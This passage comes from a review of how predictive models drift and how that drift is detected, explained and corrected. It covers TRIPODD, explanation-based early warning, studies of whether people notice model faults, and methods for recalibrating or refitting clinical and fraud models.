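5. Shuffle old and new cases together 100 times to find how large this statistic gets by chance.

In the fraud example, restoring the hour makes a difference of 0.0032 when the country is known, but none when the country is hidden, because the model then predicts 1% for everyone. TRIPODD would therefore flag both features, correctly, since the drift is in their combination. When there are many features, it samples sets of features at random, because the number of possible sets doubles with each added feature.

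Panda and colleagues simulated a rule that changed from "exactly one of A and B, or C" to "A or C". TRIPODD identified the features involved, while two detectors that tested only the inputs found none. They also used messages that readers had marked as interesting or not, with their interests switching from space to medicine. TRIPODD picked out words related to both subjects.

Nobody knew when drift had occurred in the real data, so Panda and colleagues retrained a small neural network whenever a detector raised an alarm and measured the network's average accuracy. On electricity prices, accuracy was 77.6% with TRIPODD and 74.7% with the next best detector, KSWIN, which applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to a moving window. On weather data, TRIPODD tied with two methods that track errors. On flight delays, it reached 57.2%, behind KSWIN at 59.7% and ADWIN at 57.8%, although Panda and colleagues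 claim that it performed best on every dataset. Average accuracy also measures detection only indirectly, because a detector can do well by prompting retraining at useful times without correctly identifying when any drift occurred.

TRIPODD applies a Bonferroni correction to its threshold, so with nine features each test should raise a false alarm about 0.6% of the time. But 100 shuffles cannot estimate a probability below about 1%. The overall false alarm rate could therefore approach 9% instead of the intended 5%, and with the 100 words in the message data at least one false alarm would be likely. More shuffles would solve this but require more computation.

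None of this shows whether the error rose because of new kinds of cases or a new relation between features and outcome. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) addresses that question by dividing a change in performance among the parts of the data-generating process that changed. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 10% to 18%. The new mix of cases alone would have raised it to 12%, and the new P(Y|X) alone to 14%. The mix adds 2 percentage points if it changes first and 4 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. P(Y|X) adds 4 points if it changes first and 6 if it changes second, so its Shapley value is 5. A part that did not change, or whose change did not affect performance, gets zero. The analyst has to estimate how the model would have performed if only one part had changed, which is difficult when new cases look unlike any of the old ones.

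### Whether attributions change before a model fails

Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, point out that earlier studies examined whether attributions change, but not whether they change before performance falls. Their own study of this question uses models that classify graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges, such as transactions linked by flows of money. The explanations assign an importance to each edge.

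They measured failure by conformal coverage. A conformal predictor gives a set of possible labels instead of a single label. It uses cases with known outcomes to calibrate these sets so that they contain the true label at a chosen rate, here 90%. This guarantee can fail when new cases differ from those used for calibration.

Explanations could give early warning of drift if a model can make the same prediction from more than one pattern. Suppose it can recognise a fraudulent network from either of two patterns, and drift erodes one before the other. The predictions remain correct as long as the second pattern survives, but the explanations already give it more weight. This happens even though the model is frozen, because the first pattern is less present in the new cases.

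Szandala and Raczkowski simulated 30 runs of 130 time steps for each type of drift. Their main statistic measures how much importance the originally important kinds of edge have lost. In three of four types of gradual drift, it raised an alarm a median of 8 to 13 steps before coverage collapsed. In the fourth, the alarm came 14 steps late. They then added a statistic that tracks how importance is distributed, and the two together gave 8 to 14.5 steps of warning for all four types. Because they added the second statistic after seeing the first one fail, the result for the fourth type needs confirmation on new simulations.

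The results fit the proposed mechanism. When both patterns vanished at once, there was no early warning. When one pattern thinned out gradually, the median warning came 20.5 steps early for the 18 models that could still classify well without it, and 3.5 steps too late for the other 12. The main statistic raised no alarm in 30 runs of a harmless change, but it also raised none in 30 runs in which extra background edges destroyed coverage every time.

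The researchers added a gradual drift to a real graph of Bitcoin transactions. The main statistic detected it in all 15 runs, a median of 27 steps before errors rose, and gave no false alarms in 15 runs without drift. The data also include the sudden closure of a darknet market, a real event that no label-free signal warned of.

A simpler test, which compares only how many edges each point has, gave slightly earlier warnings than the main statistic. Its median lead was 32 steps on the Bitcoin data. In the simulations, with both tests set to raise no alarm under the harmless change, its median lead was 8 steps and the main statistic's was 3. It also detected the extra background edges, but it raised two false alarms in the 15 Bitcoin runs without drift. In these experiments, explanations made alarms more specific but not earlier. It is unknown whether this also holds for credit scores or clinical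 models, although the idea of a backup applies to any model with redundant features.

### Whether explanations remain faithful

Monitoring a model through its explanations requires them to be faithful, meaning that they describe how the model actually reaches its predictions. But a faithful explanation can stay the same while the model's performance drops. In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026) added random noise to test data and ranked the features by their average absolute Shapley attribution. On a simulated dataset, a random forest's AUC fell from 0.947 to 0.846, but its top five features and their order did not change.

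They also altered age and race in COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending by American defendants. The false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model flagged, rose from 37.8% to 70.4% in the protected group and from 10.2% to 36.2% in the other group. Age was not among the five features with the largest attributions before or after the change.

Zafar and colleagues describe the added noise as covariate drift, but it also changes P(Y|X), because the outcome still depends on the original feature values and the noisy values predict it less well. Attributions are computed without outcomes, so it is unsurprising that they gave little sign of the loss. A ranking of five features is also a very coarse summary. Noise spreads out a feature's values, and usually its attributions, so a test on the full distribution of attributions might have detected the change when the ranking did not.

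As a remedy, they combine attributions with a surrogate decision tree, a classifier test and a performance estimate based on the model's confidence. This combination raised an alarm in all 22 of their main comparisons, including one in which the AUC had fallen by only 0.0001. They left testing on data without drift to future work. The surrogate tree changed in nearly every comparison, but some of this may be noise because decision trees are unstable.

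In earlier work on text, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found no general loss of faithfulness over time. *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* tested eight attribution methods on six classification tasks, using documents from the same period as the training data and from other periods. Faithfulness fell for some methods and rose for others, and an attention-based method was the most consistent. The paper also tested three select-then-predict models, which choose a passage and predict from it alone, although how they choose the passage remains opaque. These models lost only a little accuracy on documents from other periods.

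Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, examined this question using recorded features from a public dataset of card payments. Ozechi trained an isolation forest, without fraud labels, on the first 354,324 payments and divided the rest into four consecutive windows of 59,054 each. An isolation forest splits cases at random and gives high anomaly scores to those it can separate from the rest in few splits. Ozechi explained the scores with ExIFFI, which adds up each feature's contribution to the splits that isolate a payment.

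Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had statistically significant shifts, depending on the window. But with samples this large, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level can detect a gap as small as 0.6 percentage points. The average divergence between old and new distributions was very small, though the largest gaps, of 16 to 23 points, were substantial.

To measure faithfulness, Ozechi took the five features that an explanation ranked highest, replaced their values with the medians from the training period, and recorded the relative change in the anomaly score. A larger change means that those features mattered more to the score. The table compares the frozen forest with forests retrained on all the data up to the end of each window.

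| Forest scored | Features replaced | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Its own top five | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| Retrained | Its own top five | 3.6% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Retrained | The frozen forest's top five | 2.7% | 2.9% | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Retrained | Five at random | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The old explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of the new ones, and about 14 to 16 times the effect of random features. An organisation that retrains a model should therefore recompute its explanations, as Ozechi recommends. But the gap was already present in the first window and did not grow, which suggests it comes mainly from explaining one forest with another's features rather than from accumulating drift. Comparing two forests trained on the same payments with different random seeds would show how much of the gap is ordinary variation,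 but Ozechi reports no such comparison.

The frozen forest's scores fell by 9.1% over the four windows, which Ozechi interprets as a loss of faithfulness under drift, but the other results cast doubt on this. A forest trained only on the fourth window also scored lower there than on the first window, which it had never seen, so the model's age cannot explain the drop. Importance was also spread over more features in later windows, with the top five accounting for 18% of it at first and 17% at the end. Replacing those five should therefore have had less effect even if every explanation was accurate.

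The relationship between the inputs and fraud, P(Y|X), may also have changed. The isolation forest's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20, and its average precision across thresholds fell by 46%, although neither of Ozechi's two tests found concept drift. One test checked whether knowing which payments were fraudulent helps a classifier distinguish old payments from new. Because only 3% to 4% of payments were fraudulent, even a large change in the pattern of fraud might barely affect that classifier. In the other test, a random forest trained on fraud labels kept its AUC, but AUC can stay the same while risks change. As Ozechi argues, a change in which payments are unusual could have hurt the isolation forest without any concept drift, but the tests don't rule out a change in P(Y|X). The paper is a single-author preprint on one dataset, one kind of model and one explanation method, so it is better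 evidence for recomputing explanations than for any general rate at which they decay.

### How much of the gap these tools close

Explanations can reveal some of what a reader would find in a transparent model. If an opaque pneumonia model gave asthmatic patients a lower risk, as the transparent ones did, a plot of its asthma attributions would probably show it. But an attribution describes a particular patient relative to a particular background. In the fraud model, a foreign payment gets +3 at night and +1 by day, and neither number shows that only the combination is risky. With hundreds of features, the analyst sees a summary of many such numbers and has to guess which interactions produced them.

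Attributions are also a poor guide to the effects of events that have not happened yet, such as T-MACS losing its sweating field, because they describe past records in which the field may never have been blank. Rerunning an opaque model on inputs edited to simulate the event is a better way to predict its effects than any attribution.

The gap between opaque and transparent models is much narrower once outcomes are known. Attributing the loss to features tests the frozen model directly. Comparing coefficients requires a refit and can confuse drift with a shift of weight between correlated features. TRIPODD can also find a change in a feature interaction that a short logistic regression leaves out. With good tools, an opaque model may be no harder to diagnose than a transparent one, though the same tools also work on transparent models.

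That makes explanations most useful after another test has raised an alarm. *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) describes such a system for retail forecasts, in which four detectors vote on whether sales have drifted and Shapley attributions then help to find the cause. But neither this study nor the others described here compared how quickly analysts find the cause of the same drift when using a scorecard and when using boosted trees with attributions, so the claim that explanations make an opaque model as easy to maintain as a transparent one remains untested.

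## Whether people notice drift when they can see how a model works

Readable coefficients and attribution plots are useful only if somebody looks at them and draws the right conclusion. Experiments on whether people do this involve three tasks that are easy to confuse. The pneumonia model, for example, gave asthmatic patients a low risk because hospitals sent them to intensive care. A doctor might notice that the predicted risk is too low for one asthmatic patient who is about to go home. Someone reading the model might notice that its asthma rule is unsafe for deciding whom to admit. The person who maintains the model might notice that asthmatic patients have stopped going to intensive care, so the rule no longer predicts well.

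Only the maintainer has noticed drift. None of the experiments below tested whether experts can notice drift over months of use, and most tested whether people catch individual bad predictions.

### Catching a bad prediction

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four randomised experiments with 3,800 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. In most of the experiments, chance decided whether they saw a model with two features or eight, and whether they could see its coefficients. For nearly all the apartments, every version gave the same rounded prediction, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. The two-feature version was

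price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The model's weakness is easy to see, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom no matter how few bedrooms there are. The researchers exploited this by inventing an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model prices it at $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. The further a participant's own estimate was from the model's, the better they had corrected the mistake.

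People who could see the model's two coefficients were much better at guessing its predictions, by about 0.9 standard deviations in the first experiment. But they were no better at correcting its mistakes, and usually worse. The table shows how much closer they stayed to the model's wrong price than people who couldn't see the coefficients, in standard deviations calculated from the researchers' test statistics.

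| Experiment | Participants compared | Effect of visible coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 closer to the wrong price |
| 2: Prices scaled down to typical American levels | 598 | 0.34 closer |
| 3: Own estimate before seeing the model | 802 | No significant difference (0.01) |
| 4: No warning about the layout | 397 | 0.37 closer |
| 4: Warning about the layout | 403 | No significant difference (0.00) |

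These effects are small. In the first experiment the difference was about $37,000 on a price of $1.5 million. Even with an effect size of 0.37, there is only about a 60% chance that a random participant who saw the coefficients would end up closer to the wrong price than one who did not. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's price. Visible coefficients did not help people correct the model in any of the four experiments, which matters more than the size of the harm.

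Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The fourth experiment supports this, because seeing the coefficients did not worsen people's estimates for this apartment once a message had pointed out the combination. Anchoring may also have contributed to the results of the first two experiments, where participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and those who could see the coefficients guessed its inflated price more accurately. The model's size also mattered, since people who saw all eight coefficients were worse at guessing the model's predictions than people who saw none.

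Crowd workers may know little about New York property and lose nothing by being wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For six of the patients they also saw a model's predictions, which were systematically biased in three cases. About half the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

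Without the model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The researchers had made the biased model's faults easy to see. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an explanation that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, although bone density was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, that the team had expected clinicians to notice such faults and stop relying on the model. The clinicians lost accuracy mainly in specificity, meaning they more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

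Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have made matters slightly worse, or recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss. Accuracy is also an indirect measure of noticing, because a clinician who realised that the model was relying on the wrong features, but didn't know how far to correct for it, might still have given the wrong diagnosis. The explanations were for a model that classified images, so the result is weaker evidence about a scorecard, whose reader can see how much each feature counts.

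Explanations may add little even when the model is working normally. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced those predictions. The second increase was not statistically significant. The experiment was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

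Warning people that a case is unusual may help them more than showing them how the model works. Park et al. (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, converted a measure of how far a case lies from the training data into a confidence score. In their user study, the score helped participants trust high-scoring predictions and disregard the rest. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose training a second model to flag unusual cases.

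However, like other label-free tests, such warnings miss a change in P(Y|X) that doesn't affect the inputs. Making people more sceptical of every prediction isn't a good substitute, because participants' own estimates for ordinary apartments were less accurate than the model's.

### Finding a wrong rule in the model

A maintainer is more likely to inspect a whole model than to judge one case. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company inspecting a whole model. Each had a notebook with 1994 US census records, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and plots of how the model worked. Six had an additive model, and five had boosted trees with Shapley attributions. The two models were almost equally accurate.

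The researchers planted faults in the data and asked participants about the features involved. Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for wanting more tests.

| Planted fault | Found by |
|---|---|
| Age changed to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, which made predictions jump at that age | 4 of 11 |
| Three different names for federal employment | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, as two separate features | 3 of 11 |
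| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |

Participants found these faults on 11 of 44 opportunities, even though a question directed them to the right feature and the standard for success was generous. They still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One person with the additive model saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

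This participant therefore saw the jump but accepted it as a fact about income. This matters for drift because an outdated rule can look just as reasonable. A data scientist with no medical training might have come up with a plausible explanation even for the asthma term.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw the real plots, and others saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. People who saw the altered plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were not detectably more likely to voice suspicions, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across all the groups, only a third gave it a neutral or low rating for readiness.

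Many respondents did not understand the plots. Depending on the type of plot, between 1.9% and 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on its axis measured, and about half misunderstood it completely. Some thought the score was the model's prediction.

In the survey, people who used the additive model read its plots more accurately, found the work less demanding, and were more sceptical of nonsensical plots than people who used Shapley attributions. This is some of the most direct evidence that a transparent model is easier to inspect than an opaque one with explanations. But the survey compared two particular software packages, which differed in plot design as well as in model. One of the researchers, Caruana, led the work on the pneumonia model and has promoted additive models.

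### Noticing a change over time

One of Kaur and colleagues' questions was related to drift. They asked the 11 data scientists whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today if someone adjusted the incomes for inflation, and 10 raised doubts, the best result on any of the planted problems. But the data scientists had no newer records to examine, and anyone who knew the date of the data could have answered without looking at a plot. The result is good evidence that data scientists know old models go out of date, but it tells us little about whether they would notice when one had.

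One survey respondent came closer to the reasoning a maintainer needs. This person, who had only two months' experience with machine learning, noticed the jump in the age curve and suspected that it reflected one unusually prosperous generation. If so, the model would go wrong as those people grew older. The explanation was mistaken, because the jump came from the ages the researchers had changed to 38. But the respondent was right to doubt that feature, and checking the raw data could have resolved the doubt.

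Two other studies concern what people do with cases unlike the training data. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), Liu, Lai and Tan ran large randomised experiments on three prediction tasks, with both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of cases. Letting participants interact with the explanations instead of only reading them made the model's help seem more useful to them, but improved their decisions only a little. The researchers warn that interactive explanations may also reinforce people's existing biases. In *You'd Better Stop!* (2021), Chiang and Yin studied reliance on models under covariate shift. Deciding how far to trust a model on unfamiliar cases is different from noticing that familiar cases have begun to turn out differently.

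In a direct test, researchers would give maintainers a series of monthly records with a planted change in P(Y|X). Half the maintainers would work with a scorecard and half with boosted trees and attributions. The researchers would measure how long each person took to notice the change and identify the feature involved. They would also include some series without drift to count false alarms, since someone who reported every movement in a coefficient or attribution would detect drift quickly but raise too many false alarms to be useful.

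Such a study would be expensive because it would need about 64 maintainers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Kaur and colleagues observed 11 people in total, and acknowledge that a longer study might find different patterns of behaviour.

### Whether maintainers would do better

A defender of transparent models can reply that these experiments tested the wrong people. A crowd worker spends perhaps a minute on each apartment. A maintainer has more time, knows the subject, can plot any part of the model, and can ask colleagues why a curve has a strange shape. Maintainers also eventually learn the outcomes, whereas participants in the apartment experiments did not learn the true prices during the test.

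Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' own work supports this reply. They found the model's weakness by reading its coefficients, then designed the apartment with three bathrooms to expose it, and they say this would have been harder with an opaque model. Participants saw the same coefficients, which did not help them correct the model's prediction. Caruana and colleagues similarly used a plot to find the oddly recorded heart rates in the pneumonia data. However, these are faults that experts found, and nobody knows how many they missed, so the reports can't provide a detection rate.

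Experience seems to help somewhat. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately, were less willing to deploy the model, and were less confident that it was reasonable. The correlation between experience and confidence was −0.27, which Kaur and colleagues call strong, but experience accounted for only about 7% of the variation in confidence. The analysis was exploratory, and some respondents with years of experience saw nothing wrong with the nonsensical plots.

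The reply is also less convincing because professionals failed as well as crowd workers. Kaur and colleagues' data scientists could explore the data and the model freely, but still missed most of the planted faults. However, most of them hardly knew the dataset, and they weren't responsible for what the model did. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians knew the diseases well, but they judged one patient at a time and could not study the model. Neither study's participants had the combination of subject knowledge, understanding of the model and time to investigate. A maintainer with all three could plausibly notice drift sooner with a transparent model, but no experiment here tested this.

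For staff who act on individual predictions, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the model's coefficients until someone asks for them, and having staff make their own estimate first. Maintainers probably need a more specific task than looking over the plots each month, since even pointed questions about particular features often failed to make data scientists suspicious in experiments. They could check a written list of the conditions behind each important term, such as intensive care for asthmatic patients, without having to notice that a familiar curve was no longer accurate.

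## Correcting a model after drift

When a model's predictions no longer match outcomes, corrections range from changing one number to replacing the whole model. Larger corrections can fix more kinds of error, but they need a larger number of recent cases with known outcomes, and few of these are available soon after drift begins.

### From a new intercept to a new model

L is the log-odds that the deployed model gives a case. The table lists the corrections for T-MACS, the chest-pain formula with seven predictors, from least to most invasive.

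| Correction | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New intercept | a + L | 1 |
| New intercept and slope | a + b·L | 2 |
| Refitting all coefficients | a + b₁x₁ + … + b₇x₇ | 8 |
| Adding a predictor z | a + b₁x₁ + … + b₇x₇ + c·z | 9 |
| New model | Any form and any features | Depends on the model |

Fitting a new intercept, with or without a new slope, is a form of recalibration because it adjusts the scores without changing the model. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) calls refitting "model revision". *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues, 2017) calls adding predictors "extension".

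To find a new intercept, an analyst fits a logistic regression to recent cases with L as a fixed term, so that a is the only number to estimate. The average predicted risk then equals the observed event rate. In the earlier example the odds of the event halved for all 1,000 patients, so a is −ln 2, or −0.693. For a predicted probability p, this means

corrected p = p / (2 − p)

which turns 5% into 2.6% and 20% into 11.1%. The formula needs only p, so it works equally well whether the scores came from a regression or a neural network.

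Estimating a new intercept takes relatively little data. With 1,000 new patients, about 43 of whom have the event, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept a extends about 0.31 on either side of the estimate. If the analyst also estimates a slope, its interval extends about 0.40 on either side, so a model whose correct slope is 1 could easily get an estimate of 0.8 or 1.2.

Adding a predictor is harder because older records usually lack it. Nieboer, Vergouwe and Ankerst (2016), in *Improving prediction models with new markers*, found that re-estimating all the coefficients on a small new sample led to overfitting. Combining the old and new data and estimating the missing values gave consistently good models. Jenkins and colleagues prefer updating a model to building a new one because updating keeps historical data and earlier research.

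### A useless model that passes the intercept check

Suppose that both risk groups have a true risk of 8%. The model still predicts 5% for 800 patients and 20% for the other 200, for a total of 80 expected events. Exactly 80 occur, 64 in the large group and 16 in the small one, so the best new intercept is 0 and the average prediction matches the event rate. But patients with high scores no longer have the event more often than the rest, so the calibration slope is 0 and the AUC is 0.5.

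Recalibrating the intercept and slope gives a = −2.44 and b = 0, which predicts an 8% risk for every patient. These predictions are well calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat. No other adjustment of the scores would do better, because any adjustment gives patients with the same score the same risk.

Revising the model can help if its features contain information that the score has lost. Suppose 100 of the 200 patients recently had a heart attack, the other 100 have kidney disease, and the model gave both conditions a weight of 1.56. Since then, a better treatment has cut the risk after a heart attack to 2%, while the risk with kidney disease is 14%, so the average across the two groups is still 8%. Refitting changes the weight for a heart attack to −1.45 and the weight for kidney disease to 0.63. The model then predicts 2% for the heart attack patients, 14% for the kidney disease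 patients and 8% for the other 800 patients. If both conditions had carried a risk of 8%, the refitted model would have predicted 8% for everyone, and the hospital would have needed new predictors to distinguish patients by risk.

### Choosing how much to change

A refitted model always fits the cases used to refit it at least as well as a recalibrated one, because refitting can reproduce any recalibration. This doesn't mean that it will predict better next month. Closed testing, the procedure that Vergouwe and colleagues propose, therefore selects refitting only if the data reject every simpler option:

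1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If the difference isn't significant, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the original plus a new intercept. If the difference isn't significant, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with the original plus a new intercept and slope. If the difference isn't significant, recalibrate. If it is, refit.

Each comparison uses the likelihood ratio statistic, which is twice the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. The threshold for significance rises with the number of extra coefficients that refitting estimates. The table shows the procedure applied to the 1,000 patients, using the model with weights for heart attack and kidney disease and assuming events occur at exactly the stated rates.

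| Refitted model compared with | Threshold at the 5% level | Odds halved for everyone | Risks of 2%, 14% and 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.81 | 23.4 | 45.9 |
| New intercept | 5.99 | 0 | 45.9 |
| New intercept and slope | 3.84 | Not needed | 10.9 |

The procedure selects a new intercept when the odds halve and refitting when the two conditions diverge.

Vergouwe and colleagues tried closed testing on a model that estimates whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to cause harm. The model came from hospital patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer, and they applied it to 278 men whose cancer was found by screening, 49% of whom had indolent cancer. The calibration slope was 1.01, but the intercept needed to rise by 2.58. A direct test favoured the refitted model over the original (p < 0.001), but after correction for overfitting, the refitted model's calibration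 slope was only 0.86, so its predictions would have been too extreme for new patients. Closed testing selected the original model with a new intercept.

In two other examples, on brain injury and on children with fever, the procedure chose refitting, which raised the AUC by only 0.01 each time. The fever example is the only one of the three that concerns later patients at the same hospital. When the researchers drew small samples from the 2,019 children in that example, however, the procedure kept the original model 65% of the time. So when the procedure keeps the original model, there may only be too few cases to justify changing it.

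The likelihood ratio test requires a count of coefficients, which a random forest doesn't have. *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) used a nonparametric procedure from 2019 that works for any type of model. The procedure uses resampling to estimate how accurately each candidate update would predict new cases, then selects the simplest one that isn't clearly less accurate than the best. In its developers' simulations, it generally selected a new intercept when only the outcome rate had changed and refitting when the relation between predictors and outcome had changed. On veterans' hospital admissions, it sometimes selected a simpler update than later results would have justified, because the samples were small.

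### Editing one term of a transparent model

These procedures need outcomes, but someone who can read the model and knows what has changed can sometimes correct it before outcomes arrive. In the pneumonia example, asthmatic patients had a risk of 6% with immediate intensive care and 15% without it. If a hospital stops sending them to intensive care, an analyst can add 1.02, the difference in log-odds between those two risks, to the asthma term on the same day. The 15% has to come from another source, such as another hospital's records. Deleting the term would be simpler, but the model would then predict the same risk for asthmatic patients as for otherwise similar patients, which may be too low for asthmatic patients who don't receive intensive care.

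In an additive model, the analyst edits a curve instead of a single weight:

1. Plot the curve together with the number of cases behind each part of it.
2. Select the part that no longer applies and write down why.
3. Change it, for example by moving it up or down, flattening it, drawing a straight line across it, or forcing it to rise steadily.
4. Compare the old and new versions on recent cases with known outcomes, both overall and in the group that the edit affects.
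5. Re-estimate the intercept if the edit has shifted the average prediction for the wrong reasons.
6. Save the old version so that a colleague can reverse the edit.

GAM Changer, an interactive tool from 2022, lets users reshape parts of a curve, see how accuracy changes and record the reason for each edit. Physicians have used it to investigate and edit models of pneumonia and sepsis risk, and seven data scientists who evaluated it found it easy to use. This is evidence that people can edit such models, but not that edited models stay accurate for longer.

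When features are correlated, editing one term may leave much of an unwanted effect in place. Suppose nearly every asthmatic patient has a prescription for an inhaler, and the model splits a reduction of 0.6 in the log-odds equally between asthma and the inhaler. Deleting the asthma term removes only half of the reduction. If the analyst instead drops the asthma feature and refits the model to the old records, the inhaler term will move to nearly −0.6, so almost the whole reduction will remain. It is safer to keep both features while fitting the model and then edit both terms.

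Readable coefficients also help people catch a bad refit. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity*, applied a European model of complications after lung surgery to 1,085 patients in Beijing. In the original model, opening the chest instead of using keyhole surgery multiplied the odds of complications by 1.64. After the researchers refitted the model to the Beijing patients, it multiplied them by 0.40, as if the more invasive operation were safer. Only 25 patients had had open surgery. Refitting also raised the coefficient for chronic kidney disease from 0.15 to 1.54, based on five patients. The AUC rose only from 0.694 to 0.703, even though the researchers measured it on the same patients they had used for refitting. They were adapting the model to a new population, not correcting for drift over time,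 but a small sample of recent patients could distort coefficients in the same way. A surgeon could spot the reversed sign in a list of eight coefficients but might miss a similar error in a retrained neural network.

### Options for opaque models

The operator of a neural network can also add 1.02 to the log-odds of every asthmatic patient. This works as well as editing a coefficient if their odds have all risen by the same factor. Removing or replacing the effect of asthma is harder, because that effect may depend on age and other features, so there is no single term to delete. With common software for boosted trees, the operator can still require that predicted risk never fall as a chosen feature rises, but must retrain the model to do so.

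For drift that recalibration can't fix, the main options are fine-tuning, ensembles and retraining. Fine-tuning trains an existing network further on recent cases. It needs fewer cases than training from scratch, but too much of it can erase patterns that still hold. An ensemble, which suits recurring drift, combines models from different periods and gives more weight to those that have recently been accurate. Retraining fits the model again, and the operator then has to recompute any explanations as well.

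An operator who retrains a model has to choose how much old data to include. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes the trade-off for models of COVID-19 survival. A short window follows changes quickly but may contain too few patients, while a long one lags behind. The study used a window of the latest 2,000 patients.

The operator must also decide when to retrain. QRISK, a British score for the risk of heart disease and stroke, gets an update every year. Other systems update only when monitoring detects a problem. In the study of veterans' surgery described earlier, Davis and colleagues used ADWIN to detect worsening calibration in random forests and the nonparametric procedure to choose the correction. Over ten years, the system recalibrated the model for deaths twice, the model for readmissions six times and the pneumonia model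 four times. It had no option to refit the models, so it couldn't have repaired a loss of discrimination. A similar system for predicting kidney injury after a heart procedure did allow retraining. According to *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, it retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice over six years, while the original model came to overpredict risk.

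The most extreme correction is a dynamic model, which updates its coefficients with every new case and gradually discounts older ones. Jenkins and colleagues point out that this can make a model less transparent and its outputs inconsistent, since a patient's estimated risk may change from day to day even when their risk factors haven't. They also think it may be unsuitable for comparing hospitals, which requires a common standard.

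### What comparisons of updates have found

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, tested how many outcomes each correction needs. They fitted a logistic regression to a 2015 survey of American high-school students, using 14 answers to estimate whether a student had reported a suicide attempt in the past year. They then applied the model unchanged to four later surveys. The AUC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 and the calibration slope close to 1, but the score overestimated risk in three of the four surveys.

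The researchers updated the score with 250 to 4,000 new records and repeated each test 50 times. They called a score closely calibrated if its intercept was within 0.10 of 0 and its slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. The table shows the percentage of repetitions that met this standard with 1,000 records.

| Update | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New intercept | 88 | 80 | 84 | 76 |
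| New intercept and slope | 84 | 76 | 72 | 66 |
| Refitting | 22 | 54 | 68 | 70 |

With 250 records, refitting reduced the AUC by about 0.04, because a typical sample contained only 19 to 27 reported attempts. A new intercept gave a higher AUC than refitting in all 50 repetitions for every survey. In 2021 the frozen score already met the standard, and even a new intercept based on 1,000 records spoiled its calibration in 16% of repetitions. Using a model from the previous survey was not a reliable alternative to updating, since only one of three such models met the standard.

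The study strongly supports changing the intercept first when drift mainly affects the level of risk. It is weaker evidence against refitting in general. The slope had barely changed, so refitting had little to correct, and the refitted models used only new records instead of combining them with the 2015 records.

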